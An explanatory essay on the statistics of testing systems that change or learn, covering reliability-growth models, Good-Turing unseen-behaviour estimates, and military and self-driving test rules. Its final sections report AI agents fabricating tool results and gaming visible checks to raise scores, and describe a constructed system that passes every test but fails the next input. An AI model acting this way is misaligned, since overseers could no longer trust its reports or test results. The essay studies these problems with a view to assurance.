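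Suppose a 1,000-hour test has failures at 20, 90, 250 and 600 hours. The natural logarithms of 1,000 divided by each failure time add up to 8.22, so β is 4 / 8.22, or 0.49. The plain average is 250 hours between failures, but the model's estimate of the current mean is 1,000 / (0.49 × 4), or about 510 hours. Half of that estimate comes from the assumption that the trend continues. The only direct evidence about the latest version is its 400 hours without a failure, which support a claim that the mean time between failures is at least 134 hours at 95% confidence.

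A β below 1 means that fixes remove failures faster than changes add them. The model fits one smooth curve across all the fixes rather than modelling each one separately. This is reasonable for a long programme of small repairs but risky when one change can alter the whole system.

### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to the testing of a military-style command and control system. They estimated the mean time to the next failure at several points during the test.

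| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Total test time rose nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Each extra unit of reliability took 43 units of testing between the 40th and 50th failures, and 113 between the 120th and 130th. A Crow-AMSAA curve through the first and last rows has a β of 0.48. On that curve, doubling the mean time to failure takes nearly four times as much testing, and a tenfold improvement takes about 84 times as much.

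Littlewood and Strigini attribute the pattern to differences in how often faults cause failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Fixing one of these would barely improve reliability, even after years spent finding it. Better models would not help, because there is too little information about rare failures.

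Butler and Finelli asked whether reliability growth models could make it feasible to test a flight-critical system to its required reliability. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured the failure rates of six programs as they removed faults one by one. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on about 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's flight target allows about 2.8 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The program would need 23 repairs to meet it, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

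Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. This is less than the 1.14 million years for a single unchanging copy, but still far too long to be practical. The estimates also depend on extending a line fitted to six measurements across another eleven orders of magnitude. Even for a system that takes one input a minute, with testing a thousand times faster than real time, the range was 19 to 66 years.

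### The effect of a bad fix

Growth models usually assume that every fix works, or smooth occasional setbacks into the long-term trend. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a model can easily allow for a fix that does nothing by adding a parameter for its probability. A fix that creates a new fault is much harder to model, and in 1993 hardly anyone had studied the problem. If fixes keep creating faults, the failure rate eventually levels off. A single fix can also do unlimited harm, and Littlewood's rule for counting failure-free running allows for this.

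The command and control data show how slowly a growth curve would react to a bad fix. Suppose the fix after the 130th failure had made the program ten times worse, so that it failed every 105 units instead of every 1,054. The estimate would not change until the next failure. A Crow-AMSAA curve fitted to all 131 failures would then drop by less than 2%, because one short interval has little weight among so many. After ten such failures in a row, it would have dropped by only about 12%. A tester looking at the last few intervals would see the problem at once, so anyone who uses a growth curve should also watch the recent failures separately.

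The growth curve is most useful for deciding whether a programme is on schedule and how much more testing it needs. Testers can then freeze the design and run a separate demonstration to support a claim about the finished system. This is practical for modest targets. For example, if the command and control program really had a mean time to failure of 1,054, it would have a good chance of passing a test that required a third of that.

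### Waymo's disengagements

Self-driving cars have a long reliability growth record because California requires companies to report disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the car. Disengagements are far more common than crashes and tend to become less frequent as developers improve the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

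The researchers compared several models instead of choosing one in advance. After each disengagement, they used each model to predict how many miles the cars would drive before the next one, then compared the predictions with what happened. Some models were consistently too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Once corrected for their past errors, most of the models roughly agreed, with a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement at the end of the record. Waymo's data gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated the exercise to check how much this affected the results.

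A wrong forecast wastes only a test planner's time and money, but Zhao and colleagues reject basing safety decisions on a model's forecasts, even if the model has a good record. A safety decision depends on the latest version of the system, and the model has no data on that version until something goes wrong. Disengagements occur within a few thousand miles, but a version with ten times the human fatality rate would drive about 9 million miles, on average, before its first death.

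In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues add that the disengagement rate does not measure safety. A nervous driver may take over when the car is doing fine, while a dangerous moment that neither the car nor the driver notices leaves no record. As the software improves, the driver may pay less attention or trust the car too much, and so take over less often when it matters. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could also lower the rate without making the car safer.

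They do see one possible use for growth models in a safety argument. An assessor could take a model's forecast as a prior belief and then test the current version. The log would have to contain only hazardous events, and the model's high-confidence forecasts would need a proven record. By the failure-free formula, showing that a model's "99% sure" forecasts are wrong no more than one time in 100 takes 299 correct forecasts in a row. Most systems probably have too few hazardous events to supply that many.

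### Pentagon rules for systems that learn

Retraining a model is a more drastic change than most repairs because it can alter the response to every input. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The department intends to add both when their test procedures mature.

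The manual requires a test plan to state when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during test events. The plan must also identify which tests to repeat after training, track versions of the data and the models, and relate changes in performance to earlier testing. The manual warns that training on the same data twice may produce two different models. A retrained model is therefore a new version even if its developers changed nothing on purpose.

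Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, which represents real operations and includes cases unlike the training data. If the test consists of stored images with known answers, testers can run each new version through thousands of them within minutes and so repeat a modest demonstration after every update. A field exercise with crews and vehicles costs much more to repeat.

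The manual does not prohibit changes during a test. It requires the information a tester would need to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies after a change, but it gives no formula for this. After deployment, programme managers must set criteria that trigger new operational tests, and testers must help to detect drift in the incoming data and support a return to an earlier version if performance deteriorates. These precautions are sensible, but the old test results apply to a restored version only if its surroundings have not changed.

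Guidance for the developmental stage goes further towards constant testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) asks testers to look for emergent behaviour and to check whether users trust a system as much as is warranted. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor watches the system in use and can override it. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, also called for a "dynamic framework" for testing military AI, and the GAO found that the department's test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as iterative testing, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Iterative testing is a good way to find faults early, but a reliability figure for the final system still requires a demonstration on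 a frozen design. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test policies and manuals, so these rules may change.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test learned flight software. In 2023 an AI agent flew it in simulated dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Lockheed Martin, a partner in the programme, reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year, an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight (*USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA*, ASDNews, 2024). The company's figure does not separate the learned agents from the ordinary software around them. It is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour changed, because retraining can greatly change how an agent behaves without altering any code.

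Four teams flew different agents on the aircraft, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. An official on one of the programmes told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could update an agent from flight data and fly the updated version within hours. A programme manager told Breaking Defense that the flights had shown "some differences" from simulated results, though no major problems.

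Such a programme can prove very little about reliability. Even if all 21 flights had succeeded, the results would show only that the average failure rate was below about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. If the software changed before every flight, each version flew once, and one successful flight can rule out only failure rates above 95% at the same confidence level.

The crew's safety depended instead on being able to switch off the test system. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* describes a safety pilot who is always on board and can switch off this system, which runs alongside the original flight computer without replacing it. The aircraft can also switch off the test system automatically if it detects unsafe commands. In the dogfights, the pilots began with defensive manoeuvres before flying nose to nose and never had to use the safety switch, according to The Aviationist's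 *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025).

This arrangement limits the harm a bad update can do to the crew. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command on one flight in ten, and the protection misses one dangerous command in 1,000. The crew's risk is then one in 10,000 per flight. Even if an update makes the agent give a dangerous command on every flight, the risk rises only to one in 1,000, provided the agent gives no more than one per flight and the protection works as well as before. Testers can then study the protection, which changes less often, instead of proving every new agent safe.

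Whether the safety pilot and automatic cut-off still protect the aircraft as well as before depends on the agent. Zhao and colleagues make this point about cars, where new driving software creates different emergencies for the safety system to handle. In the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would close in just over a second. A pilot with ample time to correct a clumsy turn at high altitude may have none to correct the same mistake at that range. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports a later campaign that flew 27 autonomous intercepts on eight flights with outside software and a new infrared sensor, which again changed the situations that the safety pilot and automatic cut-off had to handle.

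## Estimating the chance of behaviour not yet seen

Each retrained agent on the X-62A could give a dangerous command of a kind that no earlier agent had given. A tester therefore needs to know how likely a new kind of failure is, as well as which kinds have already happened. The unseen probability is the chance that the next observation will be novel behaviour, meaning a kind that did not occur during the test. A tester can estimate this probability from the test record alone, provided that the system and its surroundings stay the same.

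The estimated chance of new behaviour depends on how the tester sorts behaviour into kinds. If the only kinds are "stopped" and "did not stop", a delivery robot will show both within an hour. If two trips count as the same kind only when the robot follows the same path to the millimetre, every trip is new. Useful kinds lie somewhere between these, and the tester should fix them before the test, just as they should fix the rule for counting failures. Even experts make sorting mistakes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a study in which specialists judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

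New kinds of behaviour can run out, or they can keep turning up for different reasons. A simple program with a few faults is like a pack of cards. Someone who keeps drawing a card and putting it back will eventually have seen all 52. City traffic may be like a large library, where a reader still meets unfamiliar words after many years, even if nobody adds a book, because most words are rare. A system that keeps learning or receiving updates may be like a daily newspaper, whose readers never run out of new words because people keep inventing them.

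### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing worked out the standard estimate of the unseen probability while breaking the German Enigma codes during the Second World War. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after him and his colleague I. J. Good. Suppose a delivery robot logs the reason for each of 1,000 stops.

| Reason for stopping | Times in 1,000 stops |
|---|---|
| Parked bicycle | 412 |
| Pedestrian | 371 |
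| Rubbish bin | 148 |
| Dog | 52 |
| Roadworks | 11 |
| Open car door | 3 |
| Fallen branch | 1 |
| Mobility scooter | 1 |
| Market stall | 1 |

Three kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of such kinds, f₁, divided by the number of observations, n:

unseen probability ≈ f₁ / n

Here that is 3 / 1,000, so about one stop in 333 should have a cause that is not yet in the table.

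We can see why this works by taking one stop out of the log and checking whether the other 999 include another of the same kind. If they don't, that stop would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. This is true of three stops in the 1,000: the branch, the scooter and the stall. We can also show this algebraically. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing by n and adding up over all kinds gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the average total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 observations.

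The formula assumes independent observations and constant probabilities, as the failure-free formula does, but nothing about how many kinds exist or how common each one is. The estimate is rough when f₁ is small. A count of three is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and the estimate is zero when no kind has been seen exactly once, even if some kinds remain unseen.

### When the number of faults is fixed

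The Good-Turing estimate is less useful when developers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. Every fault in the log then appears once, so the formula gives the average failure rate over the whole test, which is higher than the present rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives an upper limit on the present rate that requires only the number of faults at the start.

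Take a single fault that causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of surviving T hours without showing itself is e^(−λT). If it does show itself, the developers remove it and it does no more harm. On average, it therefore contributes

λ × e^(−λT)

to the failure rate after T hours. A fault with a large λ contributes little because testing has almost certainly exposed it, and a fault with a small λ contributes little because it rarely causes a failure. The table gives the figures after a million hours.

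| Fault fails on average once in | Chance that it is still there | Contribution to the failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so N faults together give

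failure rate after T hours ≤ N / (eT)

A program that starts with 100 faults therefore has a failure rate of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour after a million hours, or about one failure in 27,000 hours. A million hours without failure on the final version would support a bound about 12 times lower, but the N/(eT) bound holds even if the program failed repeatedly during its million hours.

The program reaches the bound only if every fault has a failure rate of exactly 1/T, which is unlikely. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the real failure rate is about 4.2 times lower than the bound. They also compared the bound with data from an experiment on three programs with 31 distinct faults between them, and most observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. They later extended the theory to the chance that a program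 survives a further period (*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*) and found a less pessimistic bound for faults whose rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*).

The bound assumes that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, that the operational profile stays the same, and that developers find and remove each fault at its first failure. If they need three failures to diagnose each fault, the bound is three times higher. When the program enters a new mode of use, its exposure in that mode is zero, so the bound there starts over.

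The assessor also needs a value for N. For ordinary programs, engineers can estimate it from the length of the code. Learned weights have no lines of code in which to count mistakes, so the assessor of a learning system would have to justify N in some other way.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimate to work out how many insects in a forest belong to species that nobody has caught yet. Böhme noticed that software testers have the same problem. He ran tests with a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs, and treated each input as an animal and its path through the program's code as its species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a survey of the method, says it does not depend on the programming language or the purpose of the test, so a tester could in principle apply it to the manoeuvres of a car.

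In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a program that reads image files.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated unseen probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7.0 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.76 in a million |

Between the two readings, the fuzzer tried 61 million more inputs and found about 150 new paths. It would have found about 430 at the first rate and about 47 at the second, so 150 is reasonable for a rate that was falling throughout. The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to the rate. It was 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second, although new paths had become nine times rarer.

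A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen by dividing f₁² by twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice. After 24 hours the fuzzer had seen 42 paths exactly twice, so the formula gives 107 paths still to find and about 5,200 in all. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392. Böhme describes the estimate as a lower limit, because a record contains almost no information about kinds much rarer than the ones in it.

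He proposes the unseen probability as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a security flaw. If no input has crashed the program so far, any crash would be a new kind, so crashes can be no more common than new kinds. This is correct, but the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit. After 124.8 million inputs without a crash, its 95% bound is 2.4 crashes per 100 million inputs, about 30 times lower than the estimated unseen probability. The unseen probability is more useful when the test oracle cannot recognise every failure. Engineers can then examine the 5,000 or so known paths by hand, and the unseen probability estimates how often the program will do something they have not examined. It covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so for a claim about real use the inputs must also match the operational profile.

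### When the sampler adapts

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each kind stays the same during the test. Böhme's fuzzer violates this assumption by design. Whenever an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps that input and tries variations of it, which makes neighbouring paths more likely. In the image program, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, but then it jumped. A tester who had stopped just before the jump would have thought the search was nearly complete. In another check, ten minutes into the run, Böhme forecast that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%.

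Böhme found that the error shrinks as the test goes on, because the fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it discovers something, and discoveries become rare. He suggests that testers measure the error as they go by forecasting the number of new kinds and comparing it with the number they find. Zhao and colleagues checked their forecasts of Waymo's disengagements in the same way. Böhme also excludes some tools, such as test generators that analyse the code and aim every input at an untried path. Every path then appears exactly once, so the formula gives an unseen probability of 100% until the tool has tried every path.

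A system that learns from its users also changes the probabilities during the count. The fuzzer's adaptation dies out by itself, but a learning system may keep adapting for as long as people use it. A falling estimate is therefore weaker evidence for a learning system than for a fuzzer, unless the tester has also checked that the forecasts stay accurate.

### A long tail of surprises

Bishop and Bloomfield mention an extreme case in which a program contains infinitely many infinitely small faults, so testing and correction do not lower its failure rate. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on self-driving car safety, has warned that driving may come close to this. Developers who fix each surprise and drive on are assuming that the list of surprises is limited. If surprises have a heavy tail, most of the risk lies in a vast number of situations that are each too rare to meet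 twice. Each fix then removes almost none of the risk, and surprises keep arriving about as often as before.

In a hypothetical example, two cars each meet a surprise once in a million miles, but one car has 100 possible surprises and the other has a million. Each car's surprises are all equally likely.

| | 100 possible surprises | A million possible surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in 100 million miles, without any fixes | about 100 | about 100 |
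| Kinds seen exactly once in those miles | about 37 | about 100 |
| Surprises fixed after 500 million miles, if developers fix each kind when it first appears | 99 | about 500 |
| Average distance between surprises after that | 148 million miles | 1 million miles |

The second car's developers have done five times as much repair work as the first car's, but their car is no better than when they started. The N/(eT) bound does not help them, because with N at a million it is hundreds of times higher than the rate they began with.

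During the first 100 million miles, the two cars can be distinguished by how often the same kinds of surprise recur, but not by the number of surprises alone. Most surprises in the first car's log belong to kinds that occur more than once, while almost nothing in the second car's log occurs twice. A developer who wants to know whether Koopman's warning applies should therefore sort the surprises into kinds, count the repeats, and keep logging each kind after fixing it.

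Böhme ran a fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, which included both sorts. On a program that reads JSON, a simple data format, it found an average of 2,612 paths in the first six hours and only 53 more by 100 hours. On libxml2, which reads a more complicated format, it found 5,071 paths in six hours, 7,656 in 100 hours and 10,846 in 800 hours, and the estimated total kept rising too. Libxml2 did not change during the test, so its number of paths was fixed, but so many of them are rare that the fuzzer had not found them all after a month.

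Koopman's argument is weaker if each fix covers many kinds of surprise. A rule that makes the car slow down for any object it cannot identify deals with thousands of surprises at once. If each fix to the second car removed 1,000 kinds of surprise, the surprise rate after 500 million miles would be about 39% lower instead of unchanged. Learning systems may generalise in this way, but a developer can't assume that they do without seeing the surprise rate fall on new miles, which takes many miles when surprises are rare.

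### Systems that create new kinds

Some researchers want to build AI systems that never stop producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. The observer watches the outputs in order and uses them to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The definition has two parts:

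- Novelty: for any t and any later output T, there is a still later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). A prediction method that stops learning will always meet outputs that it predicts worse.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the past always makes a given future output easier to predict.

A television showing random static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the viewer knows what to expect. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Neither case is open-ended. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows them all.

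A reliability demonstration predicts a system's later behaviour using only data collected during the test. If the system is open-ended, the novelty condition means that the prediction errors will eventually grow, however long the test was. The learnability condition means that a tester who keeps observing the system will predict better than one who stopped, but the definition does not specify how much better.

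Real systems may meet the definition only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities levelled off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a time horizon of a month. In 2024 they judged that foundation models, large models trained on huge collections of text or images, were not open-ended, because their training data are fixed. They conceded that this argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when the model works from new material in each conversation.

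### The floor from new faults

A system does not have to be open-ended for new faults to matter. Suppose that updates or learning create new faults at a rate of v per hour of running, that each fault causes failures at a rate of λ, and that developers remove each one at its first failure. If M faults are present, they cause λM failures per hour, and each failure removes one fault. The number of faults stops changing when as many leave as arrive:

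λM = v

The left side is the failure rate, so in the long run the failure rate equals v, whatever the size of the faults. Each new fault eventually causes exactly one failure, so failures must occur as often as new faults arise. Large faults cause a failure soon after they arrive, while small ones accumulate until together they cause failures just as often.

If the system starts without faults, its failure rate after T hours is v × (1 − e^(−λT)), where v is the rate at which new faults arise and λ is the rate at which each fault causes a failure. The failure rate climbs towards v. For example, if one new fault arises every 1,000 hours and each fault takes 100,000 hours, on average, to cause a failure, the failure rate climbs towards one per 1,000 hours.

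| Hours of running | Average number of faults present | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,500 hours |
| 100,000 | 63 | 1,600 hours |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 hours |

The early record is misleading. This system has about a 62% chance of running for its first 10,000 hours without a failure. If it does, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000 hours, less than a third of the rate the system is approaching.

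The program with 100 original faults had a failure rate of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour after a million hours. The system that gains one new fault every 1,000 hours has a long-run rate of 10⁻³ per hour, at least 27 times higher. After ten million hours, the first program's bound is ten times lower, but the second system's rate hasn't changed. A system with both original faults and a steady supply of new ones has a failure rate of at most N/(eT) + v. With 100 original faults and one new fault every 1,000 hours, v is the larger term after about 37,000 hours.

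Bishop and Bloomfield consider fixes and upgrades that add faults. They argue that long after the change, the limit on a new fault's contribution is nearly the same as for an old one, so their long-term prediction still holds. This is right for a single upgrade. If upgrades never stop, some faults are always only a few hours old, and for those the limit is far too high to be useful.

Developers can lower the floor by catching faults before they cause failures in use. If checks before release remove nine new faults in ten, v includes only the one in ten that gets through. Fixes that introduce new faults raise the floor. If one fix in five introduces another fault, the long-run rate is v / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times v. Slow fixes also raise the floor, because a fault can cause several failures before developers remove it.

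The lowest death rate a self-driving fleet can reach depends on whether new faults arise with each release or with each hour of use. Suppose that updates introduce one potentially fatal fault a year, and that developers correct it in every car after the first death. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 208 million miles a year, so its death rate cannot fall below one per 208 million miles, a little under half the human rate. A fleet ten times as large would have a minimum rate ten times lower, because the same yearly fault is spread over more driving. If each car instead learns separately from its own experience, a larger fleet does not lower the rate per mile, because every additional mile brings its own chance of a new fault.

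The Good-Turing estimate does not include faults that do not exist yet. A tester could log a million uses with no kind appearing exactly once, and estimate the unseen probability at zero just before an update creates a new kind. To find out whether new kinds come from a long tail or from the changes themselves, the tester can run a frozen copy of an old version alongside the current one on the same inputs. New kinds that appear only in the current version come from the changes. This comparison can measure v for common, harmless kinds within weeks, but for fatal faults it would take as long as the road tests did.

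### A system that passes every test and fails the next

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that a changing system can pass every test even though, at each stage, it would fail the next one if it stopped changing. Suppose the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the tester has tried inputs 0 to t by stage t. The version of the system at that stage answers all of those correctly and every later input wrongly. Before the tester tries input t + 1, the system changes into a version that is right up to t + 1 and wrong from t + 2 onwards.

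Such a system is easy to construct. Each version only has to compare the input with t and give a right or wrong answer, and a short program can write out the whole sequence. Nobody who looks only at the test results can tell it from a system that is always right. Gumbau Mezquita also proves a more general version for any procedure that checks a finite set of inputs, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and accepts a system if it answers all of them correctly.

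The proof is sound, but the construction depends on the sequence of tests being known. A tester who draws inputs at random from the operational profile can detect this system's failures. If 1% of real uses involve inputs beyond t, 299 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the operational profile stays the same, inputs beyond t also make up a shrinking share of real use as t grows, so the failure rate falls towards zero even though every version gives infinitely many wrong answers. Under the proposition, a single wrong answer to any possible input is a violation, whereas a reliability demonstration concerns how often wrong answers occur.

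The proposition also does not show that real systems behave like this. Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident, and leaves it to observation whether any particular system behaves this way. The result refutes the claim that a perfect test record, repeated after every update, guarantees safety, but it does not refute someone who claims only a failure rate at 95% confidence and can defend the five premises.

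Something similar could happen without malice if developers adjusted each version until it passed a fixed set of tests that they could see. Each version would then handle the tested cases correctly, but its quality on other cases would be unknown. As a precaution against this, the Pentagon requires testers to keep data that developers never see.

The same paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether the next modification will keep it safe. Engineers may still be able to check particular changes to particular systems, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself.

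### Whether new behaviour is dangerous

A developer can object that new behaviour is usually harmless. Böhme's fuzzer found 5,392 different paths through the image program, each new when first found, and none of them crashed it. A translation program that produces a sentence nobody has written before is working as intended.

The reply depends on a second number, the share h of new kinds of behaviour that do harm. If u is the unseen probability, harmful surprises occur at a rate of u × h. For the image program, the 3/n rule with n = 5,392 puts h below about 1 in 1,800 at 95% confidence, if the paths still to come are like the ones already found. They may differ, because they are rarer and developers are less likely to have thought about rare situations when they wrote the program.

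Estimating h separately does not always reduce the testing needed, for the same reason that near-miss counts alone do not give a death rate. If a car meets a new kind of situation once in a million miles, showing that at most one in 100 ends in a death takes 299 such situations, or about 299 million miles. Estimating h separately shortens testing only if the developer can obtain new situations faster than by driving.

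An assessor therefore needs some basis other than observation over time for expecting new behaviour to be harmless. One is a limit on what the system can do. A program that can only suggest words to a human editor has few ways to hurt anybody, however strange its suggestions, while a program that can spend money or steer a car has many. The limit has to hold for the current version, including any tools or permissions that an update has added.

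People also need a way to notice new behaviour in time to stop it. Hughes and colleagues argue that people guiding an open-ended system must understand its outputs at least in part, and that the system should alert them to outputs that are unexpected and possibly important. They consider this an unsolved problem because such systems are unpredictable by design and their outputs become harder to understand as they grow more complex.

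For a car, the equivalent is a monitor that recognises an unfamiliar situation and brings the car to a safe stop. A separate team can test the monitor by staging situations the developers have never seen, and 299 successes in a row would support a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence. The staged situations would have to be as hard for the monitor to recognise as real ones, which nobody can confirm in advance. However, outsiders do think of things developers have ruled out, as Ladkin and Littlewood's assessors did with the satellite jammer.

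## What learning systems have done after they were tested

Gumbau Mezquita's proof does not establish whether real systems change enough to make an earlier test misleading. Researchers and developers have seen learning systems change this much, some in training and some in public use. These cases violated different assumptions of a reliability demonstration, and in several of them the learned weights did not change.

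### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that researchers at OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. The play area has up to three hiders, up to three seekers, two ramps and several boxes that agents can move and lock in place. At each moment, the hiders gain a point if all of them are out of sight and lose one if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers' score is the reverse. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, so the hiders have time to prepare. The scoring does not reward agents for using boxes or ramps.

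| Games played in training | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| At the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
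| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding, and the box moved with them. OpenAI acknowledged on its project page that it had not known the simulator allowed some of the strategies.

Suppose a tester had counted a failure whenever a seeker got into a finished shelter, and this never happened between the first shelters and the first use of ramps. The tester would have recorded 75 million games without a failure, which by the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of one break-in per 25 million games. Soon afterwards, break-ins were common. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, the next 270 million games might have looked even safer, until the seekers learned to ride boxes.

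Freezing the hiders would not have made the claim valid, because the seekers are part of the hiders' surroundings and went on learning. The first premise therefore fails for an assessment of all the agents together, and the second fails for an assessment of the frozen hiders alone.

Watching the score would not have helped much either. OpenAI notes that it can leave unclear whether the agents are all improving or have stopped. One team's gain is the other's loss, so both teams can learn a great deal while the score stays level.

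These agents were still in training, and nobody had claimed they were finished, but a tester would have had trouble telling when they were. The computing set-up that reached locked ramps after 132 million games in 34 hours would take about three days to play 270 million. Agents trained with smaller batches never reached the locked-ramp stage, and fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the play area less. A long period without new behaviour can mean that learning has finished, that it has stalled, or that the next strategy takes longer to find.

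### Agents that rewrite their own code

The hide-and-seek agents changed in response to their opponents, but some newer systems change because their developers let them edit themselves. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for practical programs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

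Their system starts with one coding agent, built on a language model with frozen weights. In each round, an agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the agents to modify next. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. The changes included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing between them.

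Each round produced a new version, which attempted ten tasks at first, 60 if it passed that stage and 200 if it was among the strongest. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But even 200 tasks without a harmful act would show only that the version's rate of harmful acts was below about 1.5% per task, at 95% confidence, and 60 tasks would show only that it was below about 5%. Each of its descendants would need its own test. Two of the best agent's ancestors also scored lower than their parents, so a line of agents can improve greatly overall even when some updates make it worse.

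In a second experiment, the language model sometimes wrote out the results of a tool, such as a successful software test, without having run it. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues inserted markers whenever a tool really ran, and treated any marker in the model's own text as evidence of an invented result. They then set the system to reduce these inventions. They hid the checking code from the agent, because agents that could see it were more likely to raise their scores without solving the problem. The fourth premise requires a reliable count of failures, which is harder to guarantee when the system under test can rewrite its own code, and possibly the parts that produce the log.

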